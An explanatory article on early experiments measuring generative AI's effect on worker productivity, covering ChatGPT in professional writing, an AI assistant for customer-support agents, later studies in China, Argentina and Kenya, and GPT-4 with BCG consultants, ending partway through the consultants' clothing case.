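# Early experiments on generative AI and worker productivity: writing, customer support and consulting

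## What were these experiments asking, and what did the writing study find?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or computer code from patterns in large collections of existing examples. OpenAI released the best-known example, the chatbot ChatGPT, in November 2022. Earlier waves of automation had mostly reached work that could be described as a fixed sequence of steps, such as bookkeeping or assembly. Writing a tactful email can't be described that way, so writing had largely escaped automation. When ChatGPT appeared, economists had almost no measurements of how a chatbot that could write would affect workers' output. In April 2023, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond wrote of the new tools in *Generative AI at Work* that "little is known about their impacts on the job".

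Much of the interest was in whether AI would augment workers or automate what they do. AI augments workers when they keep doing the work and can produce more with its help, and it automates a task when it performs the task in their place. A job is a bundle of tasks, such as writing a press release, so a tool can automate one task and still augment the person who does the job. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, give the example of grant writers. A company could have ChatGPT produce its grant applications with minimal oversight and do without the writer. Or the writer could use ChatGPT only for the rough draft and finish more applications in a week. Output per hour rises in both cases, so a productivity figure alone doesn't show which one happened.

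AI's effect on productivity is hard to measure because people who take up a new tool differ from those who don't. They may be keener or already better at their work. Random assignment addresses this problem. If chance decides who gets AI (the treatment group) and who doesn't (the control group), the groups should be alike on average in every other respect, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the tool. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) caution that experiments in controlled settings isolate cause and effect well, but experiments in actual workplaces better show how people behave there.

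Three studies that began to circulate in 2023 supplied the first widely cited numbers on generative AI and worker productivity. Noy and Zhang tested ChatGPT on professional writing and published their results in *Science* that July. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer-support agents who received suggestions from an AI assistant, and published the final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested how AI affected management consultants' work. Their working paper came out in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026. Almost no rigorous field evidence existed when the working paper appeared, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). The tools in all three studies ran on OpenAI's GPT series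 of language models.

| Study | Workers | Tool | Design | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 college-educated professionals | ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 | Randomised online experiment | Minutes per task; grade from 1 to 7 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 customer-support agents | Chat assistant built on GPT-3 | Staggered rollout, after a randomised pilot with about 50 agents | Resolutions per hour (customer problems solved) |
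| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | Consultants at Boston Consulting Group | GPT-4 | Randomised experiment | Quality and correctness of answers |

In the support study, unlike the other two, managers decided which agents received the assistant and when, except in the small pilot. Its conclusions therefore rest on comparing agents before and after they got the assistant with others who had not.

### How the writing experiment worked

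Noy and Zhang, then doctoral students in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), registered their plan in advance and ran the experiment between 27 January and 21 February 2023. They recruited participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. About two fifths of the participants were managers, and the rest were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts and human-resources professionals. On average, participants had worked in their occupation for about ten years.

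Each participant had two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, designed to resemble work in their own field. The tasks included press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails. MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* mentions an email about an organisational restructuring and a plan for deciding which customers a company should send notifications to.

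Everyone did the first task without any offer of help. Noy and Zhang then told a randomly chosen half to register for ChatGPT, showed them how it worked, and said they could use it on the second task if they found it useful. The other half, the control group, had to register for Overleaf, an online document editor that was not particularly helpful for the assignment. Both groups had to sign up for something so that irritation or lost time would not distort the comparison. Fewer than 5% of the control group used Overleaf.

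Participants received $10 plus up to $14 in bonuses based on the quality of their work, averaging $17 an hour compared with a Prolific norm of $12. Most earned a dollar for each grade point, and some of them also earned $3 for any text that scored 6 or 7. Three experienced professionals from the same occupation graded each text. They did not know which texts ChatGPT had helped to produce and were told to treat each one as if they had encountered it at work.

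The correlation between two graders of the same text averaged 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A single grade is therefore noisy, though the noise largely cancels out in averages over hundreds of texts. Graders earned more when their grades tracked those of other graders, which gave them a reason to grade carefully but may also have led them to focus on qualities any reader notices quickly, such as fluent prose.

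### Time, grades and the gap between writers

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the treatment group took 17, a saving of 37%. Noy and Zhang reported that percentage in their March 2023 working paper, when their sample was 444. The published headline of 40% fits a slightly larger saving of 11 minutes (41% of 27), which they estimated from each person's change between the two tasks, adjusting for occupation, task order and bonus scheme. The difference is larger when measured as output. Someone who wrote such texts without a break would finish about 2.2 an hour at the control group's pace and 3.5 at the treatment group's, a rise of nearly 60%. This is the figure to use when comparing the result with a measure like resolutions per hour.

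Mean grades were 3.80 in the control group and 4.53 in the treatment group. The difference of 0.73 points is 19% of 3.80, slightly above the headline 18%. Part of that difference existed before the treatment group used ChatGPT, since the group had already scored 0.15 points higher on the first task. The percentage also depends on where the grading scale starts. This scale starts at 1, and if only the points above that minimum are counted, the same gain is 26%. The standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely results spread, allows a fairer comparison. Noy and Zhang report a gain of 0.45 SD in their text and 0.41 in the accompanying chart, with a margin of error from 0.23 to 0.59. If grades followed a bell curve, a gain of that size would lift an average text above about two thirds of the others.

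Because participants could trade speed against quality, Noy and Zhang required a fifth of them to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. In this group, texts by participants given ChatGPT scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than texts by those without it. The group was small and the difference was not statistically significant, so it supports the main finding only weakly.

All these figures compare people who were offered ChatGPT with people who were not, but the offer did not fully determine who used it. In the treatment group, 92% registered and 80% used the tool on the second task, while 10 to 20% of the control group used it anyway. Non-users in the treatment group and users in the control group both narrowed the gap between the two groups' averages. Group assignment determined whether people used ChatGPT for only 60 to 70 of every 100 participants (80 minus 20, or 80 minus 10). If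 the offer changed nothing for the rest, those 60 to 70 must account for the whole average saving, and dividing 11 minutes by 0.7 or 0.6 gives roughly 16 to 18 minutes each. Noy and Zhang report a similar correction in their supplement and call the main estimates lower bounds. Those bounds apply only to the tasks in the study, so the effect in ordinary office work could be smaller.

Dropouts could have biased the results in the other direction. The treatment group lost 11% of its members and the control group 6%. If the least patient writers quit because they had to register for ChatGPT, those who remained would look better than they should. Noy and Zhang respond that they compare each person's work with that person's own first task. They also recalculated the effects after trimming the best or worst results to even out the losses, and the findings held. In any case, a gap of five percentage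 points in dropout is far too small to produce a ten-minute saving.

Weaker writers gained more from ChatGPT than stronger ones. In the control group, the correlation between first and second grades was 0.41. This is also the slope, so a participant who was one point ahead on the first task was, on average, about 0.4 points ahead on the second. In the treatment group the figure was 0.14, so access to ChatGPT removed about two thirds of the lead that stronger writers would otherwise have kept. Some catching up happens without AI because a low grade is partly bad luck, but comparing the two groups accounts for that.

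Treated participants with low first grades gained one to two points and saved about ten minutes. Those with high first grades saved about as much time and kept their grades where they were. In the working paper, the correlations are 0.49 and 0.25, calculated from each participant's average grade, so the narrowing is closer to a half.

### What participants did with ChatGPT

Weak and strong writers could end up with similar grades for different reasons. ChatGPT might have helped the weaker ones write better, by suggesting ideas or supplying a draft to improve, or everybody might have handed in ChatGPT's writing. To find out, Noy and Zhang asked participants what they had done and saved each person's text every minute, so that a large block of pasted text would show up.

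The evidence suggests that participants mostly pasted in ChatGPT's output. In the treatment group, 33% said they had submitted its first output unedited, and 53% said they had edited before submitting. Those who reported editing mostly made slight changes, such as filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence. They stayed active for 3.3 minutes on average after the block of text appeared, and more than half of them for two minutes or less.

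Noy and Zhang also gave the graders raw ChatGPT output, and participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than this output did. The human contribution to quality was therefore too small to see, although without this comparison the rise from 3.80 to 4.53 would have looked like the result of people and software working together.

Editing ChatGPT's output may have improved the writing by too little to detect. Graders who agree only moderately will miss a slight improvement, and including participants who pasted without editing dilutes any gains from those who edited more carefully. Noy and Zhang found that participants who worked longer after pasting earned no better grades, but those who got a poor draft from ChatGPT had more reason to keep working on it, so the comparison could hide a benefit from editing. Lack of motive is a less convincing explanation, because the working paper reports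 the same absence of improvement among participants who could earn an extra $3 for a top grade.

Participants' own accounts of their time only partly fit this picture. According to the working paper, they ordinarily spent about half their time on a rough draft and a quarter on editing. With ChatGPT, the share spent drafting fell by more than half and the share spent editing more than doubled. Editing would then have taken over eight minutes of a 17-minute task, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly three minutes in the snapshots unless participants counted reading and prompting as editing.

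In their March 2023 working paper, Noy and Zhang concluded that ChatGPT "mostly substitutes for worker effort rather than complementing worker skills". They had said that evidence of people and AI complementing each other could be either substantial editing or grades above those of raw output, and they found neither. The working paper put the share who submitted unedited text at 68%, about twice the figure later published in *Science*, so accounts that rely on it make unedited pasting look more common than the *Science* article does.

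By the time of publication they had become more cautious, and said it was not obvious which of two readings to prefer. ChatGPT might be a step towards displacing writers, since it replaced the participants' effort and needed little human input, or it might augment writers' work, since participants finished much faster with it.

The data fit both readings because automation concerns the single task, while augmentation concerns the professional's wider work. The case that the software automated the task is strong, because it did the writing and people added nothing that graders noticed. Whether it also augmented the professional depends on the work around the task, such as deciding that an announcement is necessary, finding out what it should contain and taking responsibility for it afterwards. The experiment included none of this work because Noy and Zhang supplied the brief.

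Pasting may also explain why the gap between writers narrowed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call it "passive pasting" and suspect that it accounts for much of the narrowing in simple writing tasks. If so, the weaker participants did not become better writers, and an employer who finds the raw output good enough may choose to automate the work. Noy and Zhang did not set a third task without ChatGPT, so they have no evidence that anyone learned to write better.

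Participants seem to have preferred ChatGPT's prose to their own fairly often. Noy and Zhang showed some participants in the treatment group their text from the first task and let them revise it with ChatGPT. Of these, 19% replaced their text outright, 17% used ChatGPT to edit it, and 64% did neither.

### From the experiment to the office

Noy and Zhang acknowledge that the tasks suited ChatGPT. They were short, and a participant could describe each one fully in a brief prompt. They called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, which is close to what the chatbot does best. They did not require exact facts or knowledge of a particular company, which the GPT-3.5 of early 2023 could not reliably supply. The bonuses also favoured quick, competent text, whereas a salaried employee hoping for promotion may do better by showing effort or developing a personal style.

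Most of these limits followed from the method. The participants were anonymous strangers on a website with no common employer, so the tasks could not depend on inside knowledge of a company. To test accuracy, Noy and Zhang would have had to either ask participants to look up a fact or two, or assign open-ended research and pay people to check every claim. They considered the first option artificial and could not afford the second.

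Bjarnason, who has written a book on the business risks of generative AI, is harsher in *The hard truth about productivity research*. After reading the working paper and its appendices, he objected that graders of an invented task cannot notice invented facts, so they end up grading fluency. He also noted that only 66% of participants had done a similar task before, and that office writing usually passes through colleagues and several drafts.

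The point about fluency is serious. It doesn't affect the time saving, but it casts doubt on the grades, including those in the AI-alone comparison, where a human editor would have earned no credit for correcting an error. His estimate that the tool might save a couple of hours a year is much weaker, because it assumes that people would use ChatGPT only for tasks just like those in the experiment.

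Noy and Zhang's main reply is that the effects are large enough to remain even if they shrink somewhat. As a rough test, a writer still saves time if checking the facts in a text takes less than the ten minutes that ChatGPT saved. A press release with two figures would meet that test, but a report built on thirty sources probably would not. Noy and Zhang add that newer versions of ChatGPT were already more accurate and could in some cases search the internet, and that companies could give the software the context it lacked or build customised models. "You need to spend time fact-checking and writing the prompts," Noy told MIT News, conceding that the benefits might be smaller outside the experiment.

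They speculate that in the wider economy the direct effects will be somewhat smaller and that ChatGPT will complement workers more than it did in their study. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues later found productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60% in controlled experiments and 15 to 30% in field experiments, which supports the first conjecture. The experiment didn't test the second, which concerned longer, vaguer tasks in which people might go back and forth with the chatbot.

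Noy and Zhang also checked whether participants used ChatGPT in their jobs after the experiment. Two weeks later, 34% of the former treatment group said they had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the former control group. After two months the figures were 42% and 27%, so usage had grown in both groups while the gap had barely changed. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, the gap is good evidence that one short session with ChatGPT changed what people did two months later, and that many in the control group weren't using it because they lacked experience with it. The treatment group had also enjoyed the second task more and come away both more worried and more excited about AI in their occupation, but this shift in their views of AI had disappeared by the two-week survey.

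These surveys measure adoption, not output at work, but they give some idea of where the tool was useful. People used it for recommendation letters, replies to customers, brainstorming and rough drafts of emails. At two weeks they rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, down from 4.4 during the experiment. Those who did not use it fell into three groups of similar size. The first had no account or did not know about it, and the second worked where the employer forbade it or where it was usually unavailable during the day. The third said it was not useful in their jobs, mostly because it lacked the specific knowledge their writing required. One described that writing as "very specifically tailored" to customers and reliant on real-time information.

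## How did AI suggestions change the work of customer-support agents?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an assistant that, unlike ChatGPT in the writing study, had some job-specific knowledge, because its developer had trained it on one company's support conversations. The company, an unnamed Fortune 500 firm, sells business software to small firms in the United States. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. A chat lasts about 40 minutes on average, and agents spend most of that time working out what is wrong. Half of all chats concern payroll, tax or account access, while rarer ones deal with matters such as withholding an employee's wages for child support. The data cover 3 million chats between September 2019 and June 2021, and 1,636 of the 5,172 agents worked with the assistant at some point.

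The developer started with GPT-3 and trained it further on past chats, each labelled with outcomes such as how long it took and whether the agent solved the problem, giving extra weight to chats by top performers. During a chat, the assistant shows the agent suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. The customer sees none of this, and the agent can send, edit or ignore a suggestion. The assistant offers nothing on topics with too little training data. The rollout took place mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT came out. The study therefore tested an older model than Noy and Zhang did, but that model was fitted much more closely to the job.

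### Measuring the effect without random assignment

Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, while agents who never received it resolved 1.7. That gap exaggerates the assistant's effect, since the agents who later received it were already resolving 2.0 an hour without it. Comparing these agents with their own earlier work doesn't isolate the effect either, because support agents get better with practice.

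Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change among people who get something with the change over the same period among people who don't. Suppose an agent goes from 2.0 to 2.5 resolutions an hour after getting the assistant, while similar agents without it go from 2.0 to 2.2. The method credits the assistant with the difference between the two changes, which is 0.3. When thousands of agents start in different months, a regression makes the comparison for all of them at once:

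yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β·AIᵢₜ + γ·Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is agent i's resolutions per hour in month t. αᵢ represents the agent's fixed traits, such as general ability, and δₜ represents anything that affected all agents that month, such as tax season. Xᵢₜ is the agent's months of experience, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. AIᵢₜ equals 1 in months when the agent has the assistant and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of access. The estimate falls from 0.47 extra resolutions an hour with adjustments only for month and location to 0.37 after adding the agent term, and to 0.30 after adding experience.

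The method assumes that, without the assistant, the performance of agents who received it would have changed in the same way as that of agents still waiting for it. This assumption may not hold, because managers chose who went first. The agent term would account for managers simply favouring strong agents, but if they favoured agents who were about to improve anyway, the estimate would be too high.

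Logistics seem to have determined much of the timing of agents' access. Two trainers ran all the introductory sessions alongside their other duties, the contract capped the number of users, and managers sent teammates to different sessions so that service would not suffer. Output also jumped in the first month of access and then held, whereas agents who were improving on their own would have shown a gradual rise.

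As a further check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues predicted each agent's start date from the date when the first person on the team got access, which a manager could not tailor to the individual. This raised the estimate to 0.55. They also tried four newer estimators designed for staggered rollouts, where the effect may vary over time or between early and late starters. Those gave between 0.22 and 0.58, or 11% to 29% of the starting level. They describe the results as similar. Since all the estimates are positive but vary widely in size, the evidence that the assistant raised output is much firmer than the evidence for a 15% increase.

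A randomised pilot in August 2020 included about 50 agents, but the researchers have no record of who was in the control group, so they compared the 22 treated agents with everyone else who did not yet have the tool. The treated agents resolved an estimated 0.20 more issues an hour, with a confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.37. That fits the main result, but most of the benefit of randomisation is lost without the original control group.

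Resolutions per hour are available for only 56% of the monthly records, because the subcontractors who employed many of the agents did not always record whether problems were solved. The missing data is unlikely to have produced the result, since chats handled per hour, which are available for every record, rose by about as much.

### Faster chats, with little change in quality

Access to the assistant raised output by 0.30 resolutions an hour, or 15%, from a base of 1.97. Nearly all of this gain came from speed. The average chat became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter, and agents handled 15% more chats per hour. Chats per hour rose by a larger percentage than chat length fell because agents can handle several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have helped them do so. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which is not statistically significant, and customer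 satisfaction did not change.

In their 2023 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain of 14%, based on the same effect of 0.30 but a different baseline. They divided 0.30 by 2.18, the average across all agents and months, including months when the assistant had already raised output. In the published article, they divided it by 1.97, the average for the treated agents before they had the tool, which is the more natural baseline.

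The working paper's other famous figure, a 34% gain for "novice and low-skilled workers", is the estimate for the fifth of agents with the lowest skill scores, calculated on a logarithmic scale. It is sorted by skill rather than experience, so it is not the gain for new recruits. Agents in their first month gained 46% on the same scale. The published article reports a 36% gain for the lowest skill fifth, calculated directly from resolutions per hour, and a round figure of 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents in general.

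Customers also wrote in a friendlier tone to agents who had the assistant, by about half a standard deviation. The share of chats in which a customer asked for a manager fell by 0.9 percentage points from an average of 3.8%, a drop of nearly a quarter. Staff turnover among agents with less than six months' experience fell by about 10 percentage points from 25%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are more cautious about this last result, because an agent leaves only once, so they could not compare the same agent's turnover before and after getting the tool. Managers may also have given the tool to people they expected to stay.

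### Who gained

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction over the three months before they got the assistant. The lowest fifth gained 0.53 resolutions an hour. The three middle groups gained between 0.26 and 0.32, and the top fifth gained 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Less experienced agents also gained more, even among agents of similar skill. Those in their first month gained 0.71 resolutions an hour, and those with more than a year of experience gained 0.03.

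The assistant may have slightly harmed the best agents' work. They handled a few more chats per hour, but their resolution rates and customer satisfaction scores fell by small, statistically significant amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the AI's suggestions distracted these agents or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

Luck could explain part of the difference in gains between weaker and stronger agents, as with the low first grades in the writing study, because agents tend to recover from a bad three months and slip after a very good spell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that output rose after the rollout among strong, middling and weak agents, whereas the strong agents' output should have fallen if they had just been lucky before. This is only partly reassuring, since growing experience could have hidden such a fall. The results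 by experience are better evidence because luck doesn't affect how long someone has worked at a company.

New agents started at about 1.8 resolutions an hour with or without the AI assistant. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 an hour in two months, while those without it took eight to ten. Agents who received it in their fifth month had been improving at the slower pace until then, and improved faster afterwards.

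### How the assistant may have worked

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the assistant spreads the habits of the best agents. For example, top performers ask more questions before offering a solution, so they waste less time fixing the wrong problem. They might struggle to explain everything they do well, but a model trained on their chats can learn these patterns and suggest them to others. Weaker agents therefore learn more from the suggestions than the best agents, who already do most of what the assistant recommends.

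If this is right, agents who followed more of the suggestions should have gained more, and they did. Adherence, the share of suggestions that an agent used, averaged 38%. The 20% of agents with the lowest adherence in their first month gained 0.21 resolutions an hour, while the 20% with the highest gained 0.43. But agents chose how much to use the tool, and those who found it most helpful may have used it more for that reason. Adherence also rose over time, especially among agents who had ignored most suggestions at first, so many sceptics apparently changed their minds. It rose just as fast among top performers, although the quality of their work had slipped, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that some of them were relying on the tool too much. If so, future versions of the model would have fewer original solutions to learn from.

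The wording of the chats is further evidence for the theory. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software that scores how close two texts are in meaning, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Chats by the top and bottom fifths of agents scored 0.55 against each other without the assistant and 0.61 with it. An agent's own chats from different months scored 0.67 before the rollout, so by that standard the gap closed by about half. Weaker agents changed their wording more than strong ones did, as the theory predicts. But two people who paste from the same source will sound more alike whatever the source contains, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. A sharper test would compare the assistant with a version trained without the extra weight on top performers, but the study has no such comparison.

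The AI assistant also improved the agents' English. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Gemini, Google's language model, to rate from 1 to 5 how much the agents' writing sounded like a native speaker's. Scores were already high in both the Philippines and the United States, and rose by 0.25 and 0.16 points respectively.

The assistant also helped more with some problems than with others. It shortened chats by about 11% on payroll and account questions, which every agent sees constantly, by 14% on moderately rare topics, and by 12% on the rarest. A model usually does best on topics with the most examples, but even new agents need little help with common tasks such as resetting a password. The tool is therefore most useful when the model has enough examples of a problem that the agent has rarely handled. The drop from 14% to 12% is small enough to be noise. A second comparison is more convincing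 because it holds a topic's overall frequency fixed and looks at how often the individual agent had dealt with it. The saving rises steadily from 10% on an agent's most familiar topics to 14% on the least familiar.

### What happened when the assistant failed

An agent who works faster with AI suggestions may have learned from them or may just be copying them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the assistant's occasional outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, to tell the two apart. On 10 September 2020, for instance, an engineer crashed the assistant with a load test, and the share of chats without any suggestion rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. If agents had only been copying, their chats should have returned to their old length during such outages.

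When the AI assistant was down, agents who had used it for only about a month were hardly faster than before the rollout, but those who had used it for about three months were clearly faster. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed many suggestions early on. Both patterns are consistent with agents learning from the suggestions by trying them and seeing how customers reacted.

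The estimates are very noisy, however, because outages were rare. Chats during outages ranged from 0.8 minutes longer to 8.7 minutes shorter than before the rollout, depending on how long agents had had the tool, and the estimate for agents who had had it longest is indistinguishable from zero. Chats in this comparison were also getting shorter before the assistant was introduced. The time savings were larger during outages (15 to 25%) than when the assistant was working (10 to 15%), and learning can't explain why agents would do better without the tool than with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that customers may have brought different kinds of problems during outages. Some learning seems likely, but the test can't measure how much.

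### Later evidence on gaps between workers

The closest later study comes from the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba and, unlike the earlier rollout, assigned access at random. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week experiment in early 2024 with 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job. Half received an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Access cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 8.2%, or only about three seconds, and shortened whole chats by just 1.1%. Ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days stayed at 38%.

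These effects are far smaller than 15%, partly because agents used the suggestions in fewer than a third of their chats. The type of work also limited the gains. Agents handled refunds, exchanges and delivery problems in chats of under eight minutes, and company rules fixed what they could offer. The assistant could make the service quicker and more pleasant, but it could not get a customer a refund that the rules did not allow.

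The effects on weak and strong agents differed more at Alibaba. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 for the top fifth, and slightly more of the top agents' customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues doubt that the best agents relied on the tool too much, since they used it less than half as often as the weakest. They suspect that it disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once, because top agents who used it spent longer away from each customer. Luck could again explain part of the pattern, but random assignment allows a comparison with untreated agents who started in the same fifth. Even so, effects this large at the extremes seem surprising when the average effect was 0.04 points.

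Both studies compare people an employer had already selected for the same job. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of people. The researchers asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and reply to an email from a fictional boss, and gave a random group an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated. Both groups did better with AI, but the gap between them shrank by about three quarters, to 0.14.

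Minutes later, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, but 0.20 lower than more educated participants who had used it. Those who did well had both used the assistant heavily and put sustained effort into the task, which resembles the outage result for agents who had followed the suggestions closely. Because the follow-up came so soon and covered the same problem, it tests what people had taken in but provides little evidence about lasting skill.

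In Kenya, an AI business adviser widened the gap between stronger and weaker entrepreneurs. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly assigned access to the adviser among 640 entrepreneurs. They found no significant effect on average revenues or profits, but entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15%, while those who had been doing poorly did about 8% worse. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the researchers attributed the difference to how people chose among the suggestions and put them into practice.

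Cruces and colleagues cite further studies with conflicting results. In three field experiments, less experienced software developers gained more from an AI coding assistant, but in data on more than 160,000 developers, the gains went mainly to experienced ones. So the type of work alone doesn't determine who benefits. The amount of judgement needed to use the advice may matter more. A support agent sees a suggested reply to the problem on the screen and learns within minutes whether it helped, whereas a shopkeeper with a list of ideas for raising profits has to work out which one suits the business and may wait months to find out whether it worked.

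## Why did GPT-4 help consultants with one assignment and mislead them on another?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 early-career consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), whose work involves assessing business advice. They deliberately included an assignment on which GPT-4's advice would be wrong. The participants made up roughly 7% of BCG's consultants at their level, and the firm accepts about 1% of applicants.

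The researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to plan the launch of a new shoe and 373 to advise a fictional clothing company on its brands. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly divided the consultants on each assignment into three groups: one worked without AI, one used GPT-4, and one used GPT-4 after a short course on writing prompts. The averages below come from the version in *Organization Science*.

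| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe launch** | | | |
| Subtasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last subtask | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Quality (1 to 10) | 4.37 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| **Clothing case** | | | |
| Correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the reasoning (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Of the consultants given GPT-4, 97.6% used it, so these averages need much less correction for non-use than those in the writing study. The consultants also had good reason to try hard, and they weren't rewarded for speed. Those who made an honest effort received a recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, except for the bottom 5%, and supervisors were told about the top 20%.

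BCG collected the data and passed it to the researchers. Three of the nine authors worked for BCG at the time, and a fourth advised the firm on AI strategy. Those ties are a reason to be somewhat cautious about the favourable results, but less so about the unfavourable one.

### The shoe launch

The consultants had 90 minutes for 18 subtasks. They listed at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at a neglected market or sport, picked one, described a prototype, divided the market into segments, and wrote slogans, memos and a press release. The last subtask, an outline for a 2,500-word article, was long enough to keep anyone who reached it early busy.

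Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, or nearly two more out of 18, and reached the last one in 25.1% less time. The time saving may be an underestimate, because the control group averaged 84 minutes against a limit of 90 and many in it probably ran out of time.

Compared with consultants without AI, quality was 33.9% higher for those who had GPT-4 and had taken the course, and 29.9% higher for those who had GPT-4 but had not taken it. Three graders from a pool of ten business-school students scored each answer without knowing who had used AI. They followed simple rubrics for creativity, analysis, writing or persuasiveness. As in the writing study, the percentages depend on where the scale starts, but the ranking of the consultants doesn't. A randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 and the course would outscore one without AI about 98 times in 100, and a consultant with GPT-4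 but no course would do so about 93 times. Each consultant's score averages up to 18 answers, so the groups overlap far less than in the writing study.

The best-known figure is 40%, which co-author Ethan Mollick reported in 2023 in his newsletter One Useful Thing and Dell'Acqua gave to VentureBeat. It comes from the September 2023 working paper, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues found gains of 42.5% with the course and 38% without it. At that stage, two people had graded each answer, and some of the graders were BCG staff. Between the two versions of the paper, the AI users' average grades barely changed, while the control group's average rose from 4.10 to 4.37. The fall from about 40% to about 32% therefore comes almost entirely from higher grades for the work done without AI.

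To check the grades, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had five design students with footwear experience rate the creativity of each shoe idea separately, ignoring spelling and grammar. The gains shrank to 14% with the course and 11.7% without it. Three of the five then graded the answers to all 18 subtasks, and the gains were about 39% and 36%, larger than in the main analysis.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues take the agreement between such different graders as strong evidence that AI-written text was not simply fooling them. The agreement does make the tastes of business students an unlikely explanation. But the two regradings differed in a way that suggests GPT-4 helped more with developing and presenting ideas than with the ideas themselves. The difference could also come partly from the narrower criterion, since the students who rated single ideas ignored whether the ideas made business sense. All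 the graders were judging plans on paper, because nobody made or sold any of these shoes.

GPT-4 also made different consultants' ideas more alike. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found this in the working paper by using software to compare the ideas' meanings. A firm that collects suggestions from hundreds of employees who use GPT-4 might get better lists on average but fewer distinct ideas.

Much of the submitted text came straight from GPT-4. The researchers scored each answer's similarity to the closest reply the consultant had received, from 0 (every character differs) to 1 (an exact copy). Consultants' averages clustered around 0.87, which the researchers describe as essentially copying and pasting, and the course raised the figure. This resembles the light editing in the writing study, but a close match doesn't prove that a consultant made little effort, because they could have spent several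 rounds steering GPT-4 towards a good answer before copying it.

Answers closer to GPT-4's text also earned better grades, but GPT-4 probably assigned those grades itself. The result therefore deserves less weight, because a model may well give higher grades to its own prose. The fitted line in that analysis starts at 7.55 out of 10, whereas human graders, who graded lower than GPT-4, gave AI users an average below 6.

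Weaker consultants appear to have gained more. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that AI users who scored in the bottom half on an initial exercise about launching a drink improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%. (The working paper had 43% and 17%.) These figures compare AI users' scores with their own earlier scores, not with those of similar consultants in the control group, so luck could again explain part of the difference.

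### The clothing case

The clothing company, Kleding, had one brand for men, one for women and one for children. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write the chief executive a note of 500 to 750 words. The note had to name the one brand to invest in for revenue growth, support the choice with data or quotations, and suggest ways to improve the brand. The case was adapted from the kind BCG uses in job interviews.

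The spreadsheet looked complete and pointed to one brand, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant, so a reader who combined the two would choose a different brand. To take an invented example, sales figures might favour one brand, but a manager mentions in passing that its growth came from a single order that won't be repeated. In pretests, GPT-4 received the instructions, the figures and the interviews and still got the answer wrong. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, it processed the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews.

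Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand. The share fell to 70.6% among those given GPT-4 and to 60% among those who also got the course. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write in their abstract that AI users were "19% less likely" to be correct, but they say in the body of the article that the difference is 19 percentage points. Relative to the control group, the drop is about 23%. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from about 15% without AI to 35% with it.

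The course seems to have made things worse, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The course may have raised consultants' trust in GPT-4 by teaching them to get more out of it. The increase in copying on the shoe assignment fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

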